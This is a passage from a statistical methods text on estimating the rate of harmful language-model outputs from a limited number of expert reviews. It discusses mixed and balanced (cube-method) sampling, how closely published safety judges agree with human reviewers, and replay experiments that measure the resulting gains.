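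$$\pi_k^{\text{mix}}=(1-\tau)\,\pi_k+\tau\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

Zrnic and Candès proposed this mixture in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), whose method concentrates human labels on the cases where a model is least certain. They were concerned that a model's reported uncertainty might be almost zero for a case it had got badly wrong. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the same mixture and points out that it sets an explicit floor on the sampling probability, $\tau n/N$ in this notation.

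With $\tau=0.5$, every output in the running example has at least a 1% chance of review. No weight can therefore exceed 100, so a single harm the judge missed can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. If the sample is also balanced, the variance is at most about twice what balancing would achieve with equal probabilities, however bad the judge is.

Mixing in equal probabilities reduces precision most when the judge is excellent. Suppose a judge's 1,500 flags include all 1,000 harmful outputs, and a team plans to read every flagged output and 500 others. That plan would always give exactly the right rate. Mixing it half and half with equal selection probabilities cuts the reviews of flagged outputs to 765 and raises the standard error from zero to 0.018 points. With the weaker judge, the same change lowers the standard error from 0.342 to 0.217 points. Mixing therefore makes sense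 for a team that doesn't know which judge it has, because the possible loss of precision is much smaller than the possible gain.

A fixed $\tau$ is still a guess, so Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They first label a small "burn-in" sample to estimate how large the model's errors are for different kinds of cases. They then pick the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, assuming those error estimates are wrong in the most damaging way within a set limit. In large samples, if the team estimates the best mixture well, the variance is no higher than with either equal probabilities or the original ones. In a test on a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, ordinary active sampling with little burn-in data had a much higher variance than equal probabilities, while the robust version never had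 a higher variance than either.

By default, they mix by multiplying instead of adding, making the new probability proportional to $\pi_k^{1-\rho}(n/N)^{\rho}$. This pulls extreme allocations back toward equal probabilities faster. Halfway between equal probabilities and the design with 1,000 flagged reviews, adding gives 515 flagged reviews and multiplying gives about 220, which is close to the best allocation for either judge in the table. But unless $\rho$ is 1, multiplying leaves a probability of zero at zero, so a team that uses this version needs to set a minimum probability first.

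The burn-in labels use up part of the review budget and provide little information when harm is rare. A random burn-in sample of 200 outputs contains about 197 unflagged ones. The sample would include no missed harms about two thirds of the time with the original judge and 30% of the time with the weaker judge, so finding none is poor evidence that the judge is good.

Ma and Candès instead fit a smooth curve that maps the model's uncertainty to the labelling probability. The curve prevents a single odd score from producing an extreme probability and removes the need to fix $\tau$ in advance. In estimating how much more common enlarged hearts are in older patients' chest X-rays, the method matched the precision of nearly three times as many labels. This method, too, needs labelled cases to estimate the size of the errors.

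Some evidence favors giving every case the same probability of being labeled. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the version of Zrnic and Candès's election-survey experiment that decides whether to label each case as it arrives, using different values of $\tau$. Equal probabilities gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the half-and-half mixture, and three other datasets showed a similar pattern. Their analysis suggests that unreliable uncertainty scores may not fully explain this result.

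That result probably doesn't carry over to audits of rare harm. Approval of a politician is common in most groups of people, so its variance is similar across groups and allocation can help little. In the running example, by contrast, labels vary 32 times as much among the outputs flagged by even the weaker judge as among the rest, and moderately oversampling flagged outputs beats sampling with equal probabilities with either judge.

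A team that audits regularly can use its previous audit in place of a burn-in sample. Experts who read 1,711 unflagged outputs find, on average, 3.5 harms that the original judge missed, or about 10 with the weaker judge. If they find ten missed harms this month, the team should read fewer flagged outputs next month.

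## How closely safety judges agree with human reviewers

The judge in the running example catches 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.7% of the harmless ones. Both figures are invented, and the gain from balancing depends heavily on them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare real safety judges with human reviewers, but most report the percentage of verdicts that match rather than $R^2$, the share of the variance in the labels that the judge explains. The gain from balancing depends on $R^2$, and the same judge can have an $R^2$ of 0.68 on one set of outputs and 0.06 on another.

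### From counts to R²

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge's verdicts against human annotations of 500 responses from five audio-language models, which answer spoken questions. The annotators didn't know which model had produced each response, whether that model was using a safety defence, or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 183 | 3 |
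| Human: safe | 43 | 271 |

The judge matched the human label on 90.8% of the responses. Its sensitivity is 183/186, or 98.4%, and its specificity is 271/314, or 86.3%. To convert these into $R^2$, write $f$ for the share of outputs that the judge flags. Then

$$R^2=\frac{(q_0+q_1-1)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{f(1-f)},\qquad f=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

This rearranges the earlier formula for a flag to use only the sensitivity $q_1$, the specificity $q_0$ and the harmful-output rate $\theta$. In this sample $\theta$ is 37% and $f$ is 45%, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.68.

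In a log of 100,000 outputs with 1% harmful, the same judge would flag 984 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, but also about 13,600 harmless ones. Its error rates are unchanged, but $R^2$ falls to 0.06 because there are now 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one. Balancing on the flag with equal inclusion probabilities would then lower the standard error by only 3%.

The judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised far fewer false alarms. The paper's label is narrower than harm in general and covers only misaligned answers to unrelated questions from a model that has just seen examples of bad advice. Two annotators labelled 320 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third person settled their six disagreements. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 40 of the 47 misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 273. Its sensitivity of 0.851 and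 specificity of 0.989 give an $R^2$ of 0.76 in this sample. The $R^2$ would be 0.37 if 1% of answers were misaligned, and 0.06 if 0.1% were.

The earlier approximation for rare harm, $q_1P$, is recall (sensitivity) times precision (the share of flags that are correct). This is consistent with a result in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023). If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that catches 85% of them must wrongly flag at most about one in 1,200 harmless outputs for half its flags to be correct.

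### Other judges on the same scale

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified 3.66% of them as harmful. Two people labelled 1,050 of the responses, and the published totals and agreement rates are enough to reconstruct a table of counts comparing each person's labels with the judge's.

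In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses to harmful requests in English and Hausa. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% for the automated judge, but this is a share of all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that only about 75 responses were safe, and the judge wrongly flagged ten of those, or 13%.

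| Human standard | Harmful in sample | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | $R^2$ in sample | $R^2$ at 1% | $R^2$ at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 15% | 96.9% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Mishra and colleagues, first reviewer | 15% | 95.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Mishra and colleagues, second reviewer | 10% | 92.6% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
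| Lin and colleagues | 37% | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Said and Sani | 72% | 86.7% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

The invented judge has an $R^2$ of 0.42 at a 1% rate, which is a little better than the best judge in the table. At a 0.1% rate, balancing on a flag from any of these judges would not improve precision much.

False-positive rates also vary widely between judges, from 3% to 90% among the 20 models that *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested on conversations between people and AI companions. If 1% of conversations were harmful, the judge with the 3% rate would have an $R^2$ of only 0.24, even if it caught every harmful one. Under the same assumptions, a judge with a 26% rate, such as GPT-5.4, would have an $R^2$ of 0.03.

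A low $R^2$ limits how much balancing can help, but the judge can still be very useful for allocating reviews. At a 1% rate, the best allocation for Lin and colleagues' judge assigns about 1,510 of the 2,000 reviews to flagged outputs. With balancing, the standard error is then 0.103 percentage points, compared with 0.113 for the invented judge, because Lin and colleagues' judge misses 16 harmful outputs while the invented judge misses 200. Almost all of the improvement comes from the allocation, since balancing removes just 5% of the remaining variance. The result depends on a miss rate that Lin and colleagues estimated from three misses.

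### How well anyone knows the false-alarm rate

Liu and colleagues' specificity of 0.989 is based on only three false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 0.976 to 1. If sensitivity is held fixed, that interval corresponds to an $R^2$ between 0.22 and 0.85 when 1% of outputs are harmful, and between 0.03 and 0.85 when 0.1% are. A few hundred labelled outputs are enough to establish that a judge is good on a sample with plenty of harm, but too few to determine how much it would help in a log with very little. Reviewers would have to read about 3,500 harmless outputs without finding a false alarm to establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,200.

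Measured agreement also depends on which outputs are chosen for human labelling. Mishra and colleagues' judge flagged 15.5% of the 1,050 checked responses, four times its rate in the full collection, so the sample isn't representative. If harmful responses were oversampled because the judge had flagged them, the reconstructed sensitivity is too high and the specificity too low. Reweighting the first reviewer's counts to the full collection on that assumption gives a sensitivity of 0.55 instead of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.994 instead of 0.97. The $R^2$ at 1% would then be 0.26 instead of 0.19.

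### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest of these audits, has the worst results. It used 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and five ways of eliciting harmful answers, most of them attacks meant to bypass a model's safety training. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 outputs, and paid annotators who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. When the team reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not labels.

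Four widely used safety judges performed close to chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. One reached 59% accuracy, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.03 if the judge flags roughly half the outputs. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For one judge on one model's outputs, the probability of scoring a random harmful output above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across attacks (guessing gives 50%).

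These figures don't carry over to a whole log, because people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This excluded the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and would make up most of the log, and any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed. People called only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful. That share, 22%, is the flag's precision, and a flag's $R^2$ can't exceed its precision. If these flags are typical, balancing on them could remove at most 22% of the variance in a whole log, even if StrongREJECT missed no harmful outputs.

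Adding more judges would not solve the problem either, because the four judges tended to fail on the same outputs. When the other three were wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

A high agreement rate can mislead, even when a judge is compared with itself. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* has no human labels, so it can't give an $R^2$, but it measured whether each of six judges gave the same verdict when a response was translated into other languages. On advice in regulated fields, Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. It called nearly everything safe, so most of its verdicts would have matched by chance. Haiku's verdicts matched only 80% of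 the time, but its corrected agreement was 0.58. GPT-4o-Mini's verdicts always matched because it called every response safe. A team can't balance on a flag that never varies, and its $R^2$ is effectively zero.

### What a graded score can add

A graded judge score may do better than the yes/no flag assumed so far if it separates likely false alarms from clear harm. All 43 false alarms in Lin and colleagues' sample followed one pattern: the model refused, then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. Suppose a judge in the 1% log gave a middle score to 90% of these false alarms and to 10% of the harmful outputs it would otherwise flag. Balancing on the three score levels separately would then raise $R^2$ from 0.06 to 0.34.

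Training a judge on the team's own definition of harm can also help. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, on 6,998 responses, of which 3.56% were harmful. Its precision of 0.17 and recall of 0.45 imply an $R^2$ of about 0.06. After fine-tuning on other responses from the same collection, it reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.88, which implies an $R^2$ of about 0.64. The labels came from the Gemini judge, so the fine-tuned classifier may partly have learned to copy that judge's mistakes.

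### When the judged model changes

The columns for 1% and 0.1% in the table above assume that a judge's error rates stay the same on a different set of outputs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly, though it studies whether AI agents completed their tasks, not whether they caused harm. In its main dataset, 35 coding agents tried to fix the same 250 software bugs, and automated tests determined whether each fix counted as correct. Three judges saw each bug report and proposed fix, but not the test results.

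How often a judge accepted failed fixes depended strongly on which agent wrote them. As a judge, GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes. If half the fixes work and the judge accepts working fixes at its median rate of 78%, the $R^2$ between its verdicts and whether the fixes work would be 0.60 at the lowest rate and 0.01 at the highest. Judges were more likely to accept failed fixes from more capable agents. An agent's success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with how often its failures were accepted, relative to other agents' failures on the same bugs. Eight agents built on different software showed the same pattern.

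A safety judge's accuracy also depends on which model it is judging. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. Liu and colleagues ran a second audit of 80 outputs from later experiments and deliberately included hard cases. The judge, which had caught 85% of misaligned answers before, caught 14 of 34 (41%) in this audit, still with no false positives. If sensitivity were that low across a whole log in which 1% of outputs are harmful, and specificity stayed at 0.989, $R^2$ would fall from 0.37 to 0.11.

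Using error rates measured on an old model to correct a judge's verdicts on a new one can make estimates less accurate. In Li's test on 20 pairs of agent versions, this correction raised the average error in the estimated difference from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which magnifies any change in the error rates. In the running example, suppose a new model also has a 1% harmful-output rate, but its style makes the judge wrongly flag 1.0% of harmless outputs instead of 0.7%. Correcting with the old error rates would give an estimate of 1.37%.

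A balanced audit avoids that bias because experts label a fresh sample from the new model. The forecast of its precision can still be wrong, which would make the chosen sample size too small or too large. Li also provides a rare direct measurement of how much judges help with expert labels, using 1,106 recorded attempts at web tasks. The median correlation between the judges' verdicts and the experts' was 0.62 ($R^2$ = 0.38) for estimating one agent's success rate and 0.46 ($R^2$ = 0.21) for estimating the difference between two agents on the same tasks. Experts rated 17% to 33% of each agent's attempts successful, so neither correlation shows how well a judge would do when harm is rare.

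### When the reviewers disagree

Mishra and colleagues' first reviewer labeled 161 of the 1,050 responses harmful, and the second labeled 103. They agreed on 92.6% of the responses, but the first reviewer's labels explain only 47% of the variance in the second's. The judge's scores explain 48% of the variance in the second reviewer's labels and 68% in the first's. Judge error is probably not the only reason that 52% of the variance in the second reviewer's labels is left unexplained, since the first reviewer's labels leave 53% unexplained.

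A judge could predict a panel's settled verdict better than any single member does, so the agreement between two people doesn't strictly limit how well a judge can agree with the panel. Random errors in the settled labels do limit it. If 1,000 outputs in a log of 100,000 clearly break the policy, and experts miss 10% of them and wrongly condemn 0.3% of the rest, then even a judge that identified those 1,000 and no others would explain only 67% of the variance in the experts' labels. The target rate would also be 1.2% instead of 1%, because the experts would wrongly condemn more harmless outputs than they would miss harmful ones, and no sampling method can remove that difference.

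How much reviewers disagree depends on the kind of harm. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) asked three people to judge the intent behind conversations. They disagreed on 43 per 1,000 conversations for harassment and 301 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Three language models working from detailed written definitions disagreed on only 38 and 84 per 1,000, respectively. Detailed definitions may well help human reviewers too, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found unanimous verdicts that were wrong, so agreement among models doesn't prove they are right.

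Many disagreements concern borderline cases. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), reviewers disagreed most often about whether an output was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 responses, chosen to include many on which automated judges disagreed. After the raters discussed their differences, 108 responses were still ambiguous, often because the model had partly complied. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear responses. Leaving out ambiguous outputs makes a judge easier to evaluate, but an audit has to count each one as harmful or not.

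The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can change the estimated harmful-output rate more than sampling error does. In *DisaBench* (2026), which studies harms to disabled people, two annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs. Another rater judged 57 of those pairs harmful, which gave an overall rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if a pair counted as harmful only when both annotators said so, and 40% if one annotator was enough.

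When harmful outputs are rare, disagreement between reviewers can outweigh any gain from better sampling. If Mishra and colleagues' two reviewers differed by the same ratio on a log that the first considered 1% harmful, the second would put the rate at 0.64%. That 0.36-percentage-point difference is larger than the 0.22-point standard error of a simple random audit of 2,000 outputs, and about twice the 0.168-point standard error when the audit is balanced on the invented judge's flag.

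## Experiments that hide known labels and sample them again

The gains from balancing have so far been calculated from formulas, using error rates that were either invented or measured on a few hundred outputs. Replay experiments measure the gains directly, using a dataset in which people have already labelled every item, so the experimenter knows the true average. The experimenter hides the labels, gives a sampling method only the scores, and reveals the labels of the items it selects. The method then estimates the average, and the experimenter records the error. Thousands of repetitions give the method's typical error on that dataset. With 10,000 repetitions and roughly normal errors, chance changes the measured root-mean-square error by about 0.7%.

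More repetitions don't make the dataset more typical. If the judge missed 40 harmful outputs in it, a replay shows precisely how a method performs with those 40, but another log could have different kinds of misses.

No published experiment of this kind appears to test the cube method on judge scores for rare harmful outputs. The available experiments each cover part of that combination.

### The cube method with machine predictions

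*Balanced Active Inference*, by Chen and colleagues, is the closest test of the sampling method. It assumes that a model has predicted the label of every item and that the budget allows people to label only some of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one model to predict the label, and a second model to predict the size of the first one's error.
2. Set the inclusion probabilities with the half-and-half mix described earlier, using the predicted error as the measure of uncertainty.
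3. Draw the sample with the cube method, balancing on the predicted error.
4. Apply the difference estimator.

Chen and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. Two of them, "classical" and "uniform", take their names from *Active Statistical Inference*. The classical method draws a simple random sample and ignores the predictions. The uniform method gives every item the same chance of selection but uses the predictions to correct the estimate. The third, active inference with independent draws, also favors items with high predicted errors.

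The experiments used three synthetic and eight real datasets, with 10,000 repetitions. The table shows the width of the 90% confidence intervals for seven of the datasets when the budget covers 10% of the items.

| Dataset | Classical | Uniform | Active, independent draws | Active, cube method | Reduction from balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.317 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.072 | 50% |
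| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.779 | 0.363 | 0.296 | 0.137 | 54% |
| Life | 3.083 | 1.451 | 1.305 | 0.727 | 44% |
| Concrete | 7.122 | 3.937 | 3.742 | 2.641 | 29% |
| Superconductor | 3.266 | 1.671 | 1.595 | 1.168 | 27% |
| Communities | 0.0722 | 0.0516 | 0.0509 | 0.0466 | 8% |
| Post-election survey | 0.0571 | 0.0426 | 0.0403 | 0.0381 | 5% |

Each column adds one technique, first correction, then allocation, then balancing. On the synthetic linear data, balancing halves the width, as would collecting about four times as many labels. On the post-election survey, the only dataset in the table with a yes/no outcome, balancing reduces the width as much as collecting about 12% more labels would.

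Balancing narrowed the intervals at least as much as allocation did on all seven datasets. In the running example, allocation narrowed them far more than balancing did. A likely reason is that errors in predicting a numeric outcome are spread over most items, so labelling some items more often than others helps little. In a log with rare harm, the labels vary much more among the flagged outputs than among the rest.

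### Balancing on the size of an error

Chen and colleagues balance on the predicted error, whereas a team balancing on judge scores would balance on the prediction itself. Their choice makes sense because the difference estimator has already used the predictions, so only the errors are left. Write $r_k$ for the label minus the prediction. The error of the final estimate is then

$$\frac1N\left(\sum_{k\in S}\frac{r_k}{\pi_k}-\sum_{k=1}^{N}r_k\right).$$

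Let $u_k$ be the predicted size of $r_k$, without its sign. Balancing on $u_k$ removes the part of $r_k$ proportional to $u_k$. If the model's predictions are too high as often as too low among items with the same $u_k$, then $u_k$ does not predict the average of $r_k$, and balancing on it removes nothing.

A calibrated judge is such a case. Among outputs it scores $s$, the average size of the error is $2s(1-s)$, but the average signed error is zero. Balancing on the predicted error would therefore not improve the estimate.

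A raw flag, by contrast, predicts 1 for every flagged output, which is too high by 0.467 on average in the running example. The predicted size of the error is also 0.467 for flagged outputs and close to zero for the rest, so balancing on it nearly fixes the number of flagged outputs in the sample. With equal inclusion probabilities, this reduces the standard error from 0.210 to 0.168 percentage points. Giving the flag its best weight in the correction would reduce the standard error by the same amount, so balancing here only makes up for a badly scaled prediction.

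The inclusion probabilities cause a further difficulty. Suppose they are exactly proportional to the predicted error, so that $\pi_k=n\,u_k/\sum_j u_j$. Then $u_k/\pi_k$ is the same for every item, and the left side of the balancing equation becomes

$$\sum_{k\in S}\frac{u_k}{\pi_k}=\frac{|S|}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u_j ,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of items in the sample. This equals the required total whenever $|S|=n$, so the constraint only fixes the sample size. The half-and-half mix prevents the constraint from being quite so empty. If an item with an average predicted error counts as 1 towards the total, an item with no predicted error counts as 0, and one with a very large predicted error counts as almost 2.

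Chen and colleagues also prove that their method is more efficient than its alternatives "under regularity conditions". Let $f(X)$ be the average label of items with features $X$, let $\hat f(X)$ be the model's prediction, and let $\varepsilon$ be the part of the label that the features can't predict. Their large-sample variance for the balanced design is

$$V_0=E\!\left[\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\right]+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\big).$$

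Independent draws have the additional term

$$E\!\left[\big(f(X)-\hat f(X)\big)^2\left(\frac1\pi-1\right)\right].$$

According to the theorem, balancing removes the entire effect of the model's systematic errors, $f-\hat f$. A single balancing variable generally can't do that, because it removes only the part proportional to itself. The result therefore holds only if the conditions in effect make the systematic errors proportional to the predicted error, so that the model always errs in the same direction, or if the systematic errors shrink to zero as the data grow. In the second case, the additional term also vanishes, and the two designs are equally efficient.

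This makes the largest gains in the table hard to explain. Halving the interval width means cutting the variance by three quarters. Balancing on $u_k$ alone would do that only if $u_k$ accounted for at least three quarters of the weighted squared errors, and a model trained on similar data doesn't usually err so consistently in one direction. On hourly bicycle rentals, the root-mean-square error was also 30–50% lower than with the alternatives, so the gains don't come only from how the intervals are calculated. The experiments are good evidence that the cube method can beat independent draws with the same predictions, but weaker evidence about how much it would help an audit with a reasonably calibrated judge.

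### Credit-card fraud

One of Chen and colleagues' datasets does have a rare yes/no outcome. It contains 492 frauds in about 284,000 transactions, a rate of 0.17%. The balanced design had the lowest error and the narrowest intervals of the four methods.

However, the budgets in that test started at about 20,000 labels. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 35 frauds on average, while an expert audit of 2,000 outputs at the same rate would find three or four harmful ones. Although the test covers rare outcomes, it does not cover counts this small, which are the main difficulty for an audit.

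The fraud model also had an advantage over most safety judges because it learned from labelled transactions in the same dataset. A team that prompts a language model with a written policy has no such labels from its own log. If the team had thousands of expert labels, it could also use them to estimate the harmful-output rate.

### A rare outcome in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a disease is rare and a risk factor is expensive to measure. In a case-cohort study, they measure the risk factor for everyone who became ill (the cases) and for a random sample of the other participants. In *Efficient Case-Cohort Design using Balanced Sampling*, Choi and Kang (2023) drew that random sample with the cube method.

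They wanted to estimate how strongly the risk factor affects the chance of illness, which is a regression coefficient, not a rate. They therefore balanced on each person's approximate influence on that coefficient, calculated with a cheap substitute for the expensive measurement. Their simulated cohorts had 1,000 or 3,000 people, and about 10% became ill in the rare-outcome setting. They drew 2,000 samples from each cohort.

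Balancing lowered the standard deviation of the estimate by 19–26% compared with simple random sampling when the cheap and expensive measurements had a correlation of 0.8, and by 4–10% when the correlation was 0.5. Adjusting the weights of a simple random sample afterwards gave almost the same results, as the theory of correction predicts. Doing both gave very little further improvement.

Choi and Kang also ran a version that sampled from the whole cohort, leaving the number of cases in the sample to chance. A sample of 100 from a cohort of 1,000 then contained only about ten cases. With samples of this size, a continuous risk factor and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.389 for simple random sampling, 0.293 with adjusted weights and 0.268 with balancing. With samples of 200, adjusted weights and balancing were practically equal, at 0.153 and 0.154. This fits the earlier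 argument that balancing beats adjusted weights mainly when the sample contains few informative cases, although the 9% difference in samples of 100 is modest.

They then used real data on 3,915 children with Wilms tumor, a kidney cancer, of whom 669 relapsed. The expensive measurement was a central laboratory's classification of the tumor tissue, and the cheap substitute was the classification by the child's own hospital. Each sample included all the relapsed children and 648 others, including everyone in the smaller groups. The next table shows the standard deviations over 2,000 samples.

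| Coefficient | Simple random sampling within groups | Balanced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the disease | 0.220 | 0.083 | −62% |
| Tumor diameter | 0.0139 | 0.0049 | −65% |
| Tissue type (central laboratory) | 0.166 | 0.130 | −22% |
| Tissue type × age, first year of life | 0.243 | 0.240 | −1% |
| Tissue type × age, after the first year | 0.043 | 0.047 | +8% |

Balancing made the coefficients for stage and diameter, which were available for every child, much more precise. The gain was much smaller for tissue type, which only the central laboratory could determine, and there was no gain in estimating how the effect of tissue type changes with age. In an audit, the expert's verdict corresponds to the laboratory's, so the 22% is the more relevant figure.

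The parallel with an audit has an important limit because the researchers knew from the start which children had relapsed and used that information in the balancing. An audit team doesn't know in advance which outputs are harmful, so it can't balance on that.

### Judge scores for language-model outputs

The best evidence on automated judges comes from *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, in which Liu and colleagues replayed human evaluations of language-model outputs. In three of their four datasets (AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3), people chose the better of two answers, and two language models, Mistral and Qwen, acted as judges. The fourth, AttributedQA, has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. People decided whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and the automatic tool AutoAIS provided the scores.

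They sorted the items into ten equal-sized score ranges, separately for each task group if there were any, and drew about a quarter of the items in each range. This is equal-probability balancing on ten yes/no variables, one for each range, so the results are direct evidence for that form of balancing.

The table compares it with a sample of the same size that ignores the scores. The first column of results gives the mean squared error without score ranges, divided by the error with them. The last two columns give the results when the judge's scores also determined how many labels each range received, and the results the best possible allocation would have achieved. Where two figures appear, the first is for Mistral and the second for Qwen.

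| Dataset | Error without score ranges | Variance removed by the ranges | Change from score-based allocation | Change from the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 1.23, 1.40 | 18%, 29% | −0.4%, +2.8% | −1% to −3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1.07, 1.16 | 7%, 14% | −0.2%, +3.9% | −1% to −3% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.42, 1.62 | 30%, 38% | −3.0%, −7.1% | −7.5%, −11.1% |
| AttributedQA, 19 systems | 1.48 to 2.96 | 32% to 66% | −49.5% to +71.7% | −7.8% to −69.3% |

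Without score ranges, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and roughly 1.5 to 3 times as high on AttributedQA. The benefit of score ranges also depended on the judge. Qwen's scores were more useful than Mistral's on every preference dataset.

To check that the gain came from the information in the scores, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores at random among the items. Sampling from ranges of shuffled scores gave almost exactly the same error as ignoring the scores, with average error ratios between 0.999 and 1.001. So the theoretical claim that balancing on a useless score does no harm also holds on real labels.

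A repeat of the comparison sampled 5% of each pool, which is closer to what an audit can label. The ten ranges still removed 32–66% of the variance on AttributedQA and 6–36% on the preference data. Two ranges often did nearly as well as ten, but for one system, RTR-2, two removed 35% of the variance and ten removed 64%. More ranges can also hurt when labels are scarce. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3 and Qwen's scores, five ranges per task group gave a slightly lower error than ten, which left 30 of the 40 resulting groups with only two labels each.

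### What correction added

Correcting the estimate barely helped once the score ranges had been used to choose the sample. Even the further 1–5% reduction mentioned earlier relied on coefficients that Liu and colleagues calculated from all the hidden labels, whereas a team would have to fit them to its own sample. Fitting a separate coefficient for each range raised the error by 3–9% on the preference data. Fitting one per task group and shrinking it towards zero changed the error by less than 1% on the preference data and by −2.5% to +0.4% on AttributedQA.

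Correction did reduce the error when samples were drawn without using the scores. On the preference data, a fitted linear calibration reduced it to between 62% and 95% of its original level, while sampling by score range instead reduced it to between 62% and 93%. These ranges are almost identical, which is good evidence that balancing and correction remove the same part of the variance.

The gain in precision from using a judge's scores depends on how well they match people's judgments. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, trained a small component to adjust a language-model judge's internal calculations so that its ratings followed the spread of human ratings more closely. They then estimated average human ratings with 10% of the items labelled. On two datasets, using the adjusted judge reduced the variance of the estimate by about 28% compared with using the labels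 alone, which is equivalent to having 38–39% more labels. The unadjusted judge gave little benefit and sometimes made the estimate worse. Training the component required a separate set of human ratings, which a team would have to pay for unless it already had them.

### When score-based allocation helps and when it backfires

Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to estimate how much the human labels vary in each range, and gave more labels to the ranges with more expected variation. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. It had little effect on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, where even a perfect allocation could have lowered the error by only 1–3%.

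Results for two systems illustrate why allocating labels by judge score can reduce or increase the error. For RTR-2, all the answers within each of the five lowest score ranges had the same human label. Labeling answers in those ranges gave the team no new information, and moving those labels to the other ranges halved the error. For Post + reranking, the judge scored answers in the highest range at almost 1, but people found only 77% of them supported. Because the scores implied that those answers hardly varied, the range received five labels instead of 25. By the usual variance formula, its contribution to the squared error grew more than sixfold, and the total error rose by 71.7%.

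A log of mostly harmless outputs resembles RTR-2 if the judge's low scores are reliable. If the judge confidently scores some harmful outputs as harmless, the log resembles Post + reranking, except that the overconfidence is at the bottom of the scale. The team can't tell which case it has from the scores alone.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence by making the judges' probabilities more or less extreme. Sharpening turned a probability of 0.8 into 0.94, and softening turned it into 0.67. The score ranges stayed the same, so only the allocation changed. Sharpening raised the error in 26 of 27 combinations of data and judge, while softening lowered it in 20. In one of the 20, softening helped even though it made the scores less accurate on average, so part of the benefit probably came from the more even allocation itself.

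Softening this much would be excessive in the running example. If it were applied to the true harmful shares of 53% and 0.2%, flagged outputs would get 72 reviews instead of the optimal 289. With balancing, the variance would be 35% above the minimum but 38% below that of a balanced sample with equal probabilities.

A milder safeguard worked well in the replays. Liu and colleagues spread the first fifth of the labels evenly over the ranges and allocated only the rest by score. This gave a lower error than an even allocation for 17 of the 19 systems, up from 13 without the safeguard. The increase in error for Post + reranking shrank from 72% to 25%, and RTR-2 kept its full gain. These results support mixing in some equal-probability sampling when a judge's reliability is uncertain.

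They also used the labels from that first fifth to learn where the judge was wrong and to help allocate the remaining labels. On its own, the learned allocation did worse than the score-based one for all 19 systems. Averaging the two lowered the error for 17 systems, typically by about 7%, but on the preference data it helped in only one of eight cases. Averaging all the labels within a range after they have influenced the allocation also creates bias, which reached 1.8 percentage points with the learned allocation. A bias close to that size would be too large for an audit of a 1% rate. Some methods avoid the bias, but with the fully learned allocation they beat simple even sampling for at most one of the 19 systems.

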